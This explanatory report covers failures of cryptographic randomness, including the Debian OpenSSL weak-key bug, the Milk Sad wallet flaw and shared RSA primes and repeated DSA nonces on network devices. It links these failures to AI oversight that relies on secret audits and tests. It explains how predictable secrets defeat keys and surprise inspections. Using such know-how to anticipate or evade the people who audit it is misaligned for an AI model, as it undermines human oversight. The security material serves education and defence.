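# What failures of cryptographic randomness teach about safety mechanisms that depend on secrets

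## What does it mean for a safety mechanism to depend on a secret?

Some safety mechanisms work only as long as somebody cannot guess a secret. An encryption key, for example, is a secret number that keeps a message private because an eavesdropper would have to try too many numbers to find it. Similarly, a surprise inspection shows how a restaurant kitchen looks on an ordinary day because the owner does not know which day to prepare for. Both mechanisms fail once the other side can predict the secret. If the eavesdropper can narrow the key down to a few thousand candidates, a computer will try them all in under a second. If the owner knows that the inspector comes on the first Tuesday of the month, the owner will clean the kitchen for that day. Neither failure is easy to notice, since the encrypted message still looks like gibberish and the inspector still files a good report.

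People who oversee AI systems rely on mechanisms that depend on secrets. They review randomly chosen transcripts of a system's work, test the system without telling it, and withhold the answers to the questions they score it on. The cryptographic cases come first because investigators have fully documented their causes. For example, in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) found weak keys on network devices across the internet, reproduced the faults in three pieces of software that such devices commonly run, and identified the behaviour responsible.

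### Secret, unpredictable, unbiased

The word "random" covers three properties, and a value can have one without the others. A value is secret if only its holder knows it, unpredictable if nobody knows it before a certain moment, and unbiased if nobody can influence it.

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes fresh random values at fixed times. Nobody can predict a value before it is published, but it isn't secret, because everyone can see it afterwards. The *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal standards for cryptography, ran a prototype that posted 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST warned users not to use the values as secret keys. They are well suited to running a lottery or choosing which records an auditor will open, where outsiders may want to check afterwards that the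 draw was fair.

A participant can also influence a random value without being able to predict it at first. Suppose that several people produce a shared random number by each committing to a hidden contribution, then revealing it in turn. Nobody can predict the result at the start. But the last person to reveal has seen all the other contributions, so they know the result before anyone else and can withhold their own contribution if they dislike it. *RANDGENER* (2023), a design for a randomness beacon run jointly by many participants, describes this last-revealer problem and lists unpredictability and bias-resistance as separate requirements. *SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022), a survey of such beacons, does the same.

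This distinction affects which sources of randomness an auditor can use. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a scheme for drawing audit samples using a public beacon. Any replacement for that beacon must produce values that nobody can predict before a scheduled time and anyone can verify afterwards. The paper rules out RANDAO, the shared randomness of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, because some of the participants who produce it can bias it.

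This report also uses "biased" in its older statistical sense, in which a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time is biased even though nobody is steering it.

A cryptographic key has to stay secret for as long as the messages it protects matter, while the date of a surprise inspection only has to stay unpredictable until the inspector arrives. Either safeguard fails if the person it guards against can influence the choice of key or date. For example, a restaurant owner who can get an inspection postponed whenever the kitchen is dirty doesn't need to predict the date.

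### From physical noise to a key

A computer follows instructions, so it cannot make an unpredictable number by calculation alone. It has to collect the unpredictability from somewhere. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the usual route, which has four steps:

1. An entropy source gathers unpredictable bits from a physical or system process, such as thermal noise in a circuit or the exact timing of mouse movements.
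2. A fixed calculation cleans the bits of statistical bias. Fewer bits come out than went in.
3. The cleaned bits become the seed, the starting value of a pseudorandom generator. This is a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random.
4. Programs take numbers from that sequence. Some become keys. Others become nonces, numbers that a sender should use only once; most nonces travel in the open, though in some signature schemes they must stay secret too.

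The seed can be small. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005), a guide for internet engineers, says that a few hundred random bits at start-up or once a day are enough, few enough for a person to produce by tossing a coin. The current US standard, NIST's *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025), requires the entropy source to deliver at least 192 bits of entropy (the measure defined below) to start most generators at a strength of 128 bits. A source that gives five bits of entropy in every eight-bit sample would need 39 samples.

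Once a generator has its seed, it only does arithmetic, so the same seed always gives the same output. Eastlake and colleagues give the example of a system with 128-bit keys, which allow 2¹²⁸ possibilities. If the generator takes an eight-bit seed, there are only 256 possible seeds and so at most 256 keys. An attacker can list them all by running the same generator on every seed. A more complex algorithm cannot lengthen the list, because each seed still gives only one key, and it may shorten the list by giving two seeds the same key.

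For the same reason, later steps in the chain cannot repair a fault at its start. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018) states that if the underlying noise fails, no other component can make up for the missing entropy.

Stretching a seed is still sensible when the seed is long enough, because trying every possible seed then takes more computing power than anyone has. NIST estimates that an attacker who can carry out 2⁹⁶ encryptions has about one chance in four billion of succeeding against a generator with 128-bit strength. But anyone who obtains the internal state of a pseudorandom generator can compute everything it will produce until it receives a fresh seed. Physical noise doesn't have this weakness. As NIST points out, someone who sees which faces the dice are showing still cannot predict the next roll.

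### Entropy and min-entropy

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a value is to someone who does not know it. When all values are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values. A four-digit PIN chosen uniformly at random has log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of entropy. Someone guessing it would need about 5,000 attempts on average, and each additional bit would double that number.

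When some values are likelier than others, the standard measure is the one that Claude Shannon introduced, the average of −log₂ p over all values, weighted by how often each occurs:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The average can badly mislead a defender. Eastlake and colleagues imagine a generator of 128-bit keys that produces zero half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other values. Zero has a probability of one half, so it contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. Each of the other values has a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁹, and together they contribute ½ × 129 = 64.5 bits. The total is 65 bits (the guide prints 64, but its formula gives 65), yet an attacker who tries only zero will break half of all the keys.

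Min-entropy is the measure that catches this. It looks only at the likeliest value:

H_min = −log₂ (max pᵢ)

The faulty generator has a min-entropy of −log₂ ½, or 1 bit. The best single guess against a source with H bits of min-entropy succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴴ. Shannon entropy here gives half its weight to a huge number of keys that the attacker will never try. Attackers try the most likely value first, so min-entropy is the relevant measure, and both NIST standards use it. The two measures are equal when all values are equally likely, and otherwise min-entropy is lower.

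| Source | Shannon entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) | Chance that the best first guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN, drawn evenly | 13.3 | 13.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 128-bit key from an evenly drawn 8-bit seed, every seed giving a different key | 8 | 8 | 1 in 256 |
| 128-bit key that is zero half the time | 65 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 128-bit key, drawn evenly | 128 | 128 | 1 in 2¹²⁸ |

The PIN has 13.3 bits of min-entropy only if a machine chooses it uniformly at random. If one customer in ten picked the same PIN, the min-entropy would fall to 3.3 bits. The same calculation applies to inspections. If an inspector chooses evenly among 250 working days, the date has 8 bits of min-entropy. If the inspector comes on the first Monday in January every other year, that falls to 1 bit, and an owner who cleans the kitchen just for that day will be ready for half of all visits.

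Min-entropy also lets us state the limit on pseudorandom generators exactly. A given seed always produces the same output, so the output of the most likely seed is at least as likely as the seed itself. The output's min-entropy therefore cannot exceed the seed's, regardless of the algorithm or the output's length.

Sönmez Turan and colleagues define entropy relative to what an observer knows before seeing the result, so it depends on who is guessing. A printed table of random digits, an example from Eastlake and colleagues, is hard to predict for someone who has never heard of the book but offers no protection against someone who owns a copy. Entropy is also a property of the process that produced a value, not of the value itself, as NIST stresses. A bank that draws four-digit PINs uniformly at random has a source with 13.3 bits of entropy, while a bank that gives every customer 7294 has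 a source with none. A customer who sees only the PIN 7294 cannot tell which bank issued it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

An attacker has to know the algorithm to try every seed, but the classic argument against relying on a secret algorithm dates from January 1883. In *La cryptographie militaire*, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as translated into English in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system should "not demand secrecy" and may "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The third is that the correspondents can change the key at will. Cryptographers now speak of Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known.

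Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. He used "secret" to mean a system's tables, dictionaries and devices, as distinct from its key. An army that wants all its officers to write in cipher has to give this equipment to many people, and then any battle one of them fights in can compromise it, even if nobody turns traitor. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

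A key is a better secret to depend on because it is small, few people need to hold it, and its owners can replace it without replacing anything else. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential, but also a "deceptive" advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through the upheavals of a long campaign. Once the enemy has worked out a key, they can immediately read every later message that uses it. Replacing a key limits the damage from a loss, but the key still has to be hard to find.

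Another reason to rely on a secret key rather than a secret design is that the key's owner can calculate from its entropy how many guesses it will withstand, provided the source of randomness is sound. Nobody can do this for a hidden design. A hidden design also goes without outside review. Software developers sometimes quietly design their own pseudorandom generators, and Bernstein and colleagues report that these usually prove unsafe once the public can examine them. That observation covers only designs that became public, but defenders have to plan for theirs becoming public too.

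The same principle applies to restaurant inspections. Suppose an inspectorate announces that every restaurant has a one in twenty chance of a visit each month, and keeps secret only the names it has drawn. If the list leaks, that month's visits are no longer a surprise, but the inspectorate can draw a new list the next month. An inspectorate that relies on owners not knowing what its inspectors look for can't recover this way, because owners who find out won't forget.

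A published design can still contain a back door, a hidden property that lets anyone who knows a certain secret defeat a system that is secure against everyone else. Even without a back door, the system's security depends entirely on the key, and therefore on the seed used to generate it. An attacker who has the published algorithm and can list the possible seeds can also list the possible keys.

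## How did a two-line change make Debian's keys guessable?

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separately written programs. Ubuntu and several other systems derive from it. One of Debian's programs is OpenSSL, a library that other software uses to generate keys and encrypt connections. From September 2006 to May 2008, Debian's copy of OpenSSL generated keys from a seed with about 15 bits of randomness, and the software using those keys kept working. The fault, catalogued as CVE-2008-0166, began with an attempt to remove some warning messages.

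### The warnings and the question

Valgrind is a tool that watches a program as it runs and reports mistakes in its use of memory, such as reading memory that the program has never written to, which holds whatever was there before. In April 2006, a Debian user complained that Valgrind was reporting this mistake inside OpenSSL's random number generator (Edge, 2008, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*). Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006) dates the complaint to 19 April and names the user as Richard Kettlewell.

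OpenSSL's developers deliberately added leftover memory to the generator. Ben Laurie, a core member of the team, later explained in *The perils of security tools*, a mailing-list exchange, that this could do no harm and might do some good. But any program that asked OpenSSL for random numbers could set off a stream of warnings, which made it hard for other programmers to find a real error among hundreds of false ones.

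Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's OpenSSL package, traced the warnings to two lines of code. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reproduces his 1 May message to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list, in which he proposed disabling both lines. He added, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). The only effect he could see was that it might receive less entropy. Within hours, someone with an OpenSSL address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." This person belonged to the OpenSSL team but not to its core, according to *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008). The next morning, a correspondent from outside the project also agreed.

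Debian's changelog lists the change under 4 May 2006, but Roeckx had put the edited file in the wrong place, so the change had no effect until he moved the file on 17 September.

### What the two lines did

OpenSSL's generator mixes everything it receives into a running value called the pool. One function adds entropy to the pool, for example from the operating system's random number device, and another draws random numbers out. Both functions contained the same line of code, which mixed the contents of a block of memory into the pool.

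In the output function, the block was the space that the calling program had set aside for its random numbers. OpenSSL mixed in the space's existing contents before filling it. The line that did this was unnecessary, and OpenSSL already had a setting that turned it off for users of Purify, a commercial tool similar to Valgrind.

In the input function, the block contained the entropy being added to the pool. Valgrind complained about this line too, because the block sometimes had unused memory at the end. Edge (2008) explains in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that removing the output line might slightly reduce the entropy in the pool, while removing the input line stopped any from getting in. In *The actual change*, Kettlewell (2008) corrected people who concluded that OpenSSL had relied on leftover memory for its security. The change had also cut off the reliable entropy that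 was added through the same line.

To guard against an empty pool, OpenSSL kept a running estimate of the entropy it had collected and would not produce random numbers if the estimate was too low. But the input function updated that estimate separately, so, as Cox points out, it kept rising as though entropy were still arriving.

Very little else went into the pool, which started at zero. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) lists what could still change it: the size of each block, the quantity of random numbers requested, and the process number, which the operating system assigns to each running program. The sizes and quantities depend mostly on which program is running, so they hardly vary from one machine to the next. OpenSSL included the process number so that two copies of a program with identical pools would not produce identical output, and nobody had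 intended it to be secret.

### Fifteen bits

Process numbers on these systems ran from 1 to 32,767, according to the Debian Wiki, so the seed had at most about 15 bits of entropy (log₂ 32,767). A user who chose a 4096-bit key over a 1024-bit key got a longer key, but it was still one of only 32,767 possible keys of that length. An attacker trying each in turn would need about 16,000 attempts on average.

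A guesser who doesn't know what kind of machine made the key has three times as many keys to try. Computers differ in how they store a number in memory, so the same process number gave different keys on three types of machine. Yilek and colleagues found another factor of three in OpenSSL's command-line tools. These tools were meant to add saved random data to the pool from a file that some users had in their home directory. With the bug, the key depended on whether the file existed but not on what it contained. When the file was missing, the key also depended on whether the version of OpenSSL was older or newer.

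| What the guesser has to try | Possible keys of one type and size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Process numbers | 32,767 | 15.0 |
| Process numbers on three types of machine | 98,301 | 16.6 |
| The same, with three states of the saved file (counting 32,768 process numbers) | 294,912 | 18.2 |
| A 128-bit seed, for comparison | 2¹²⁸ | 128 |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume every process number is equally likely. Yilek and colleagues expected low numbers to dominate, since people might generate keys soon after starting a machine. Each weak key revealed the process number used to generate it, so they could check. Low numbers were only slightly more common, so the min-entropy was probably not far below the limit.

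There are so few possible keys that an attacker can list them all. Yilek and colleagues estimate that generating every key takes hours to days, and this has to be done only once for each key size. Most keys in the affected systems come in pairs, a public half that the owner hands out and a private half that the owner keeps. Anyone with the full list can look up a public half and find the matching private half, without stealing anything from the owner or influencing how the key was made.

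The list was equally useful for defence. Debian and Ubuntu distributed blacklists of the weak keys so servers could detect and refuse them.

### How the fault came to light

Luciano Bello found the fault by accident. He needed many primes for a project, and some of them kept repeating, according to a chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a first-person account of finding the fault nearly a year before Bello did and not reporting it.

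Debian restored the input line on 8 May 2008 and published its advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), on 13 May. In it, Weimer told users to install the corrected package and then replace every key that the faulty versions had generated. The update fixed key generation but left existing keys guessable.

### Why the weak keys spread

Many of those keys were no longer on the machines that had made them. SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer, lets users identify themselves with a key pair instead of a password. They keep the private half and copy the public half to every machine they want to use. If an affected laptop had generated the pair, anyone who could guess the private half could log in to all of those machines, including ones that had never run Debian. *Impact of the Debian OpenSSL vulnerability* (de Kok, 2008) warned users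 of CentOS, which did not have the bug, that it might still affect them. Ubuntu's *CVE-2008-0166* (2008) lists OpenSSL in the 6.06 release as unaffected, but Ubuntu sent that release the blacklist of SSH keys anyway.

Keys for DSA, a signature scheme, were at risk even if they were generated on an unaffected machine. Each DSA signature needs a secret nonce, and affected machines used the faulty generator to produce it. Weimer therefore advised treating any DSA key that had ever signed anything on an affected machine as compromised.

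Passwords were also at risk, because an eavesdropper who had recorded an SSH session protected by a weak key could now decrypt the session and read any password sent in it. Edge reports that Debian suspended key-based logins on its own servers and reset every password.

Some connections stayed safe even though one end had a faulty generator. In a common form of web encryption at the time, the visitor's browser chose the session's secret and sent it to the server encrypted with the server's public key. Yilek and colleagues point out that a server with a faulty generator did not weaken such a connection, provided its long-term key was sound, because the server did not supply the secret. Most browsers did not use OpenSSL, so the bug did not affect the secrets they chose.

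### Why they lasted

Replacing a key takes more work than installing an update. SSH users had to generate new keys, copy them to each remote machine and delete the old ones. When a server's key changed, everyone who connected to it saw a warning that somebody might be eavesdropping. Weimer (2008) prepared users for this warning in *New openssh packages fix predictable randomness*, because the software shows the same message during a repair as during an attack.

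A website also needed a new certificate, a statement from a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to that site. To measure how long replacement took, Yilek and colleagues contacted more than 50,000 web servers roughly every day for 173 days, starting four days after the advisory, and found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable at the start, 30 percent still were at the end. Earlier research on serious software flaws had found that administrators fixed about half of affected machines within 10 to 20 days and did most of the fixing within a month. Here, weak keys continued to go out of use slowly for almost six months, partly because their certificates were expiring on schedule.

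Certificate authorities made some of this worse. In 34 cases, a site or a group of servers sharing a certificate got a new certificate but still had a weak key. In 24 of these, an authority had certified the same weak key again. Another 22 servers had sound keys when first surveyed and later switched to weak ones.

Yilek and colleagues suggest that some delay in replacing certificates may have been rational. An attacker who had worked out a site's old private key could keep impersonating the site after the replacement, because the old certificate remained formally valid and most browsers did not check whether an authority had revoked it. A new key did protect future traffic from eavesdroppers, but that benefit built up day by day, so an administrator may have felt no urgency.

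The keys were still in use five years after the advisory. A 2013 survey, cited in *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017), found them on 31,111 SSH servers, or 0.34 percent of those with RSA keys, the most common key type.

Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, found more of the weak Debian keys in email. Mail servers use DKIM to sign outgoing messages so that the recipient's server can check that a message came from the domain it names. The domain's owner publishes the public key for this check in the internet's address directory. Böck collected 355,055 DKIM records with valid RSA keys from a list of the million most popular domains. A weak Debian key appeared in 855 of them (0.24 percent), which would have let anyone forge signed mail from those domains. The affected domains included those of Cisco, Oracle and 1Password.

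The 855 records held only 22 different keys. One key appeared in 777 records, mostly because customers of a single mailing company, Cakemail, had pointed their records at the company's own record. Böck speculates that the keys survived because companies set them up when the DKIM standard came out in 2007, in the middle of the faulty period, and then forgot them. The standard does not require anyone to change keys. The Czech search company Seznam at first rejected his report because it no longer used the key. But a recipient's server will accept any signature that matches a published key, whether or not the owner still signs with it.

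### A 32-bit seed

A seed can be far larger than Debian's and still be too small. In 2023 researchers disclosed a flaw they named Milk Sad in Libbitcoin Explorer, a tool for creating bitcoin wallets. Anyone who knows a wallet's private key can spend its coins. The tool derived that key from a general-purpose random number generator seeded with 32 bits from the computer's clock. This allowed about 4.3 billion possible wallets, 131,072 times as many as Debian's 15 bits would allow, but an ordinary computer can try them all. Thieves had already emptied some of the wallets before the disclosure.

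In August 2025, the analysis company Arkham reported a much larger theft that had never become public. It said someone had taken about 127,000 bitcoin from LuBian, a Chinese mining operation, in December 2020. The Milk Sad researchers linked the wallets to keys with the same 32-bit weakness. In October 2025, US prosecutors filed to confiscate a matching hoard of bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, as the proceeds of fraud. None of this established who had moved the coins in 2020.

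### Who was to blame?

Laurie blamed Debian, writing in *The perils of security tools* that its maintainers "had not understood the bug before fixing it". Many others concluded that nobody should fix a bug they don't understand. *Thoughtfulness on the OpenSSL bug* (2008) argued that this rule is close to useless, since people often believe they understand code when they don't. The rule also fits Roeckx badly, because he knew he didn't understand the code and asked the people who should have understood it.

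His question could have been better. He quoted the two lines without naming the functions that contained them, and he said the problem came up while debugging, so the replier may have thought he wanted to disable the lines only temporarily. A commenter suggested that reading to Cox, who also thinks the replier probably never looked at the code. Debian then didn't submit the change to OpenSSL, where a proper review comparing the file before and after would likely have exposed the mistake.

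The best evidence that the code itself was at fault comes from *The actual change* (Hudson, 2008). Hudson, who used to handle vulnerability reports for the security company RSA's software kits, read the patch after the advisory, when he already knew that it contained a disastrous error. He still missed the difference between the two lines on first reading, so more care from Roeckx would not have reliably prevented the mistake. A short comment saying that all entropy entered the pool through the input line would probably have prevented it. When asked whether the code explained its odd use of memory, Laurie (2008) quoted a comment from a related function and conceded that it "didn't really explain why".

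The faulty edit lasted 20 months because it made keys insecure without stopping them from working. A weak key encrypts a message and opens a login just as a strong one does, since neither operation depends on how many other keys the machine could have produced. Since May 2006, Debian had refused to build the package if OpenSSL's own tests failed, but the faulty versions passed them. The process number also helped to hide the problem. Cox observes that without it, the generator would have been completely predictable and someone would have noticed much sooner. The remaining variation made most keys look different from one another but was far too small to protect them.

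Debian never put the output line back. In 2013 people were still asking why part of the old patch remained, and Roeckx answered in *Valgrind patch leftovers* (2013) that nothing was wrong with it. OpenSSL eventually dealt with the false warnings in version 1.1.0, according to *Test 168 failed on Beaglebone* (Stenberg, 2019).

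## Why did so many network devices generate the same keys?

Debian's weak keys all came from one faulty library, but in 2012 Heninger and colleagues found weak keys on routers, firewalls, server management cards and other network devices from more than 50 manufacturers, running several kinds of software. Some devices had shipped with a key already installed. Many others had generated their own keys with a sound algorithm, but soon after they were first switched on, when they were all still in almost the same state.

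### A scan of the whole internet

Heninger and colleagues measured how often poor randomness produced bad keys in practice. In October 2011 they used 25 rented Amazon servers to scan every public address in IPv4, the internet's main addressing system. Finding the machines that answered took 25 hours, and fetching their certificates took up to four more days. They collected 5.8 million different certificates from 12.8 million machines that used TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Between February and April 2012 they also collected 6.2 million different SSH host keys from 10.2 million machines. Servers use these keys to prove their identity to people logging in.

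At least 60 percent of the machines had the same key as some other machine. Most of this repetition was harmless. Hosting companies often use one key on many addresses, for instance, and Google used one key for several of its sites. The team set such cases aside and counted the rest:

| Problem | TLS machines | SSH machines |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer default keys | 670,391 (5.23%) | 981,166 (9.60%), including keys repeated through low entropy |
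| Keys repeated through low entropy | 43,852 (0.34%) | Included above |
| RSA keys that shared a prime with another key | 64,081 (0.50%) | 2,459 (under 0.03%) |
| DSA keys exposed by repeated nonces | Not tested | 105,728 (1.03%) |

The most common problem on TLS machines was default keys, which do not result from faulty generators. The manufacturer puts one private key into the software for a device, and every unit has that key unless its owner changes it. The scan found 90,779 consumer routers of a single model with the same certificate. Anyone who buys one of these routers, or studies a copy of its software, can extract the private key they all share.

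The harm this does depends on what the key is for. Böck points out in *Broken cryptographic keys in embedded devices* that a stolen host key lets someone impersonate the device, but that some manufacturers have also built in a key that authorises logins, which lets anyone who extracts it log in to every unit remotely. Manufacturers still do this. *PKfail* (2024) examined 80,000 images of the firmware that starts a computer and found that 10 percent used keys not intended for production. Among images from the previous four years, the figure was still 8 percent.

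### Two keys with one prime in common

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Multiplying two primes is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product when the primes are large and well chosen. The largest such product that anyone had publicly factored by 2012 was 768 bits long, and factoring it had taken a team of researchers several years.

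The protection disappears if two keys share a prime. Suppose that one device has the public number 10,403 and another has 10,807. Each is the product of two primes and looks sound alone. But there is a quick way to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers without factoring either of them, which is to keep dividing and taking the remainder:

- 10,807 divided by 10,403 leaves 404.
- 10,403 divided by 404 leaves 303.
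- 404 divided by 303 leaves 101.
- 303 divided by 101 leaves nothing, so 101 divides both of the original numbers.

Dividing each key by 101 gives its other prime factor, so 10,403 = 101 × 103 and 10,807 = 101 × 107. For two 1024-bit numbers, the whole calculation takes about 15 millionths of a second.

There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰ primes of the size that a 1024-bit key needs, so two properly generated keys should never share one. Heninger and colleagues checked 11.2 million different RSA numbers, which they had collected themselves or taken from an earlier survey. Comparing every pair would have taken 30 years, but a faster method took 1.3 hours and used about $5 of rented computing. They found 2,314 primes that each divided more than one number, which was enough to compute the private keys for 16,717 public keys.

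Nearly all the broken keys belonged to network devices, and keys that shared a prime usually came from the same manufacturer. The largest group was Juniper firewalls, of which the team identified 46,993 and broke the keys of 27 percent. A software bug in IBM's remote management cards made them choose from only nine primes, which can form just 36 different pairs, and the scan found 576 of these cards sharing those 36 keys.

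Most of the broken keys protected the login page of a router or similar device, and few protected anything as valuable as an online shop. Only two of the affected TLS certificates came from an authority that browsers trusted, and both had expired. *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger, 2016) argues that the keys mattered more as a visible symptom, because a device with a failed random number generator was probably insecure in other ways that a scan could not detect.

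### The first minute after start-up

Many of the devices ran Linux, which offered programs two sources of random numbers. The first, /dev/random, made programs wait whenever Linux estimated that its available entropy was low. Linux often underestimated, so programs had to wait even when there was plenty of entropy. The second, /dev/urandom, returned numbers immediately, regardless of the estimate. The documentation advised against /dev/urandom for long-lived keys, but all the open-source software that Heninger and colleagues examined used it by default. They concluded from developers' mailing lists that programmers disliked the unpredictable waits and wrongly believed that /dev/urandom was always secure.

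On a new router, this is how the failure unfolds:

1. The router starts for the first time. Linux normally collects entropy from the timing of key presses, mouse movements and disk activity, but the router may have no keyboard, mouse or disk. It also has no random data saved from an earlier session.
2. Linux holds back any entropy it does collect until it estimates that it has enough (192 bits in the version that the team tested). Until then, /dev/urandom calculates its output from its starting state alone.
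3. The router's SSH or web server starts up, finds that it has no key, and generates one from that output.
4. Another router of the same model goes through the same steps and gets the same numbers.

The team reproduced this on a desktop computer. They turned off some of its entropy sources to imitate a cheap device without a working clock, then started it 1,000 times and read from /dev/urandom at the point where the SSH server would normally start. The output was completely predictable. In a typical start, Linux did not reach its threshold until 66 seconds after power-on, well after the SSH server had read its random numbers. The experiment shows that the gap existed, but not that it caused every weak key in the scan, because the team had no physical access to the devices and some of the weak keys came from machines running Windows or FreeBSD instead of Linux.

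Identical starting states explain why some devices generated identical keys, but not why other keys had only one prime in common. To explain those, the team looked at OpenSSL, which mixed the current time, in whole seconds, into its pool whenever it drew a random number. Generating one key takes dozens or hundreds of draws. If two routers start in the same state with their clocks at the same value, and both finish before the clock advances to the next second, their keys are identical. If the clock advances while they are choosing their first prime, small differences in speed make this happen at a different draw on each router, and the keys share no prime. If it advances later, the routers have already chosen the same first prime, and only their second primes differ.

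The team tested this by generating 14 million keys in OpenSSL while controlling every source of entropy. Keys with a shared prime appeared only for the starting times the explanation predicted.

The small amount of extra entropy that OpenSSL added therefore made some keys easier to break. Without it, the two routers would have had the same key, and an outsider would still have needed to get the private half from one of them. Because the keys differed, the outsider could break them using only the two public keys. The clock added enough variation to make the keys look different, much as the process number had in Debian.

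### Why a repeated nonce exposes the key

Even a well-made DSA key can leak through the signatures made with it. The signer calculates each signature from the message, the long-term private key and a fresh secret nonce. A recipient who knows the message but not the key or the nonce has one equation with two unknowns, which they can't solve. If the signer reuses the nonce for a second message, the recipient has two equations with the same two unknowns and can solve for both using ordinary algebra. The reuse is easy to spot because one part of a DSA signature depends on the nonce but not on the message. In 2010 the hacking group fail0verflow used repeated nonces to recover Sony's key for signing PlayStation 3 software.

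Heninger and colleagues collected 9.1 million DSA signatures from SSH servers and found 4,365 that shared a nonce with another signature. These revealed only 281 private keys, but 105,728 machines were using them. In about 90 percent of the cases, the matching signatures came from separate machines that had generated the same key and then the same nonce. A machine that never repeated a nonce could therefore still have its key exposed by a machine it had never contacted.

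In Dropbear, a small SSH server popular on such devices, the problem could continue long after start-up. Dropbear took a seed from Linux once, at launch, and from then on added only a counter. Two servers that launched with the same seed would therefore produce the same series of nonces. The team found two machines on the internet doing this. Making extra connections to one moved it ahead in the series. Making the same number of connections to the other brought the two back in sync, and they were still in sync an hour later.

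Arjen Lenstra and colleagues, who independently found the shared primes at about the same time, concluded that RSA was "significantly riskier" than DSA. Heninger and colleagues disagreed because their scans had exposed far more SSH machines through DSA nonces than through RSA primes. They blamed the software that generated the numbers rather than either algorithm. The counts support them on SSH, and the DSA count is probably far too low because the team took at most two signatures from most machines.

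A signer can avoid repeated nonces by calculating each one from the private key and the message, so that different messages get different nonces even if the random number generator fails. Dropbear already had a similar option, but its developers had left it off by default. This method still depends on a correct calculation, as Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues showed in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (2025). They studied PuTTY, a login program that had calculated its nonces since 2001 because its developers did not trust random number generators. In 2014 PuTTY's developers reused the code for newer kinds of key. One of these needed 521-bit nonces, but the code produced only 512 bits, so the first nine were always zero. With 58 signatures, the researchers could recover the private key more than half the time, and any SSH server would see one signature each time the user logged in.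 PuTTY's maintainer corrected the calculation in 2024.

### Making programs wait for a seed

Heninger and colleagues recommended that Linux offer a generator that makes programs wait until it has a proper seed, and never makes them wait again. The maintainers released a first set of improvements in July 2012. Two years later they added a system call, getrandom(), that works this way, so a program that tries to generate a key too early now pauses instead of receiving predictable numbers. Böck considers it unlikely that a modern Linux system would generate keys with shared primes.

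A device with no physical source of entropy might have to wait a very long time for it. Heninger and colleagues therefore also advised manufacturers to include a hardware random number generator, or to load a different random seed into each unit at the factory. Many manufacturers already give each unit its own network address there. They advised programmers to generate keys when a device first needs them rather than when it first starts.

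### What manufacturers and owners did

The Linux fix did not help devices already in use. In 2012 the researchers notified 61 manufacturers, 37 of them about weak RSA keys. Only five of those 37 published a security advisory, and about half never replied. In a follow-up study, Hastings and colleagues broke 313,330 of the 81 million different RSA keys found in scans from 2010 to 2016.

Hastings and colleagues found almost no sign that owners had fixed their devices. Juniper published its advisories in 2012, yet the number of its devices with weak keys kept rising for two years. Overall, about 1,100 addresses with Juniper devices changed from a weak key to a sound one, and about 1,200 changed the other way. The largest fall came in April 2014, after the disclosure of Heartbleed, an unrelated flaw in OpenSSL. Nearly 30,000 Juniper devices disappeared from the scans within weeks, apparently because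 owners took them offline or blocked outside access. Meanwhile, Huawei, D-Link and others had begun selling vulnerable products. The researchers suspect that the eventual decline came from new devices with newer versions of Linux, but could not test this.

Website certificates shared primes far less often than device certificates did. In 2019, Kilgallin and Vasko reported in *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* that about 435,000 of the 75 million certificates they had gathered by scanning the internet, or 1 in 172, shared a prime with another. They found only five that did in a sample of 100 million from Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that browser-trusted authorities issue. They attribute the gap overwhelmingly to devices. Most of the scanned certificates dated from 2015 to 2017, so the rate may already have been lower by the time they published.

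Later surveys suggest it did fall. *Detecting Weak Keys in Manufacturing Certificates* (Chi, Enright and McGrew, 2023) lists the issuers of about 3,500 broken certificates from internet scans in early 2021. In *Surveying public keys used on the Internet*, Lenski (2025) gathered about 20 million keys of various kinds and found no large shared primes except among leftover Debian keys. More than half of those 20 million keys came from Certificate Transparency logs, where shared primes were already rare, but 2.7 million came from TLS servers. At the rate Kilgallin and Vasko measured, about 15,000 of the server keys would have been weak. Among the SSH keys that programmers upload to code-sharing sites, Bäumer and colleagues found 56 otherwise sound keys with a reused prime in June 2023 and none in January 2025.

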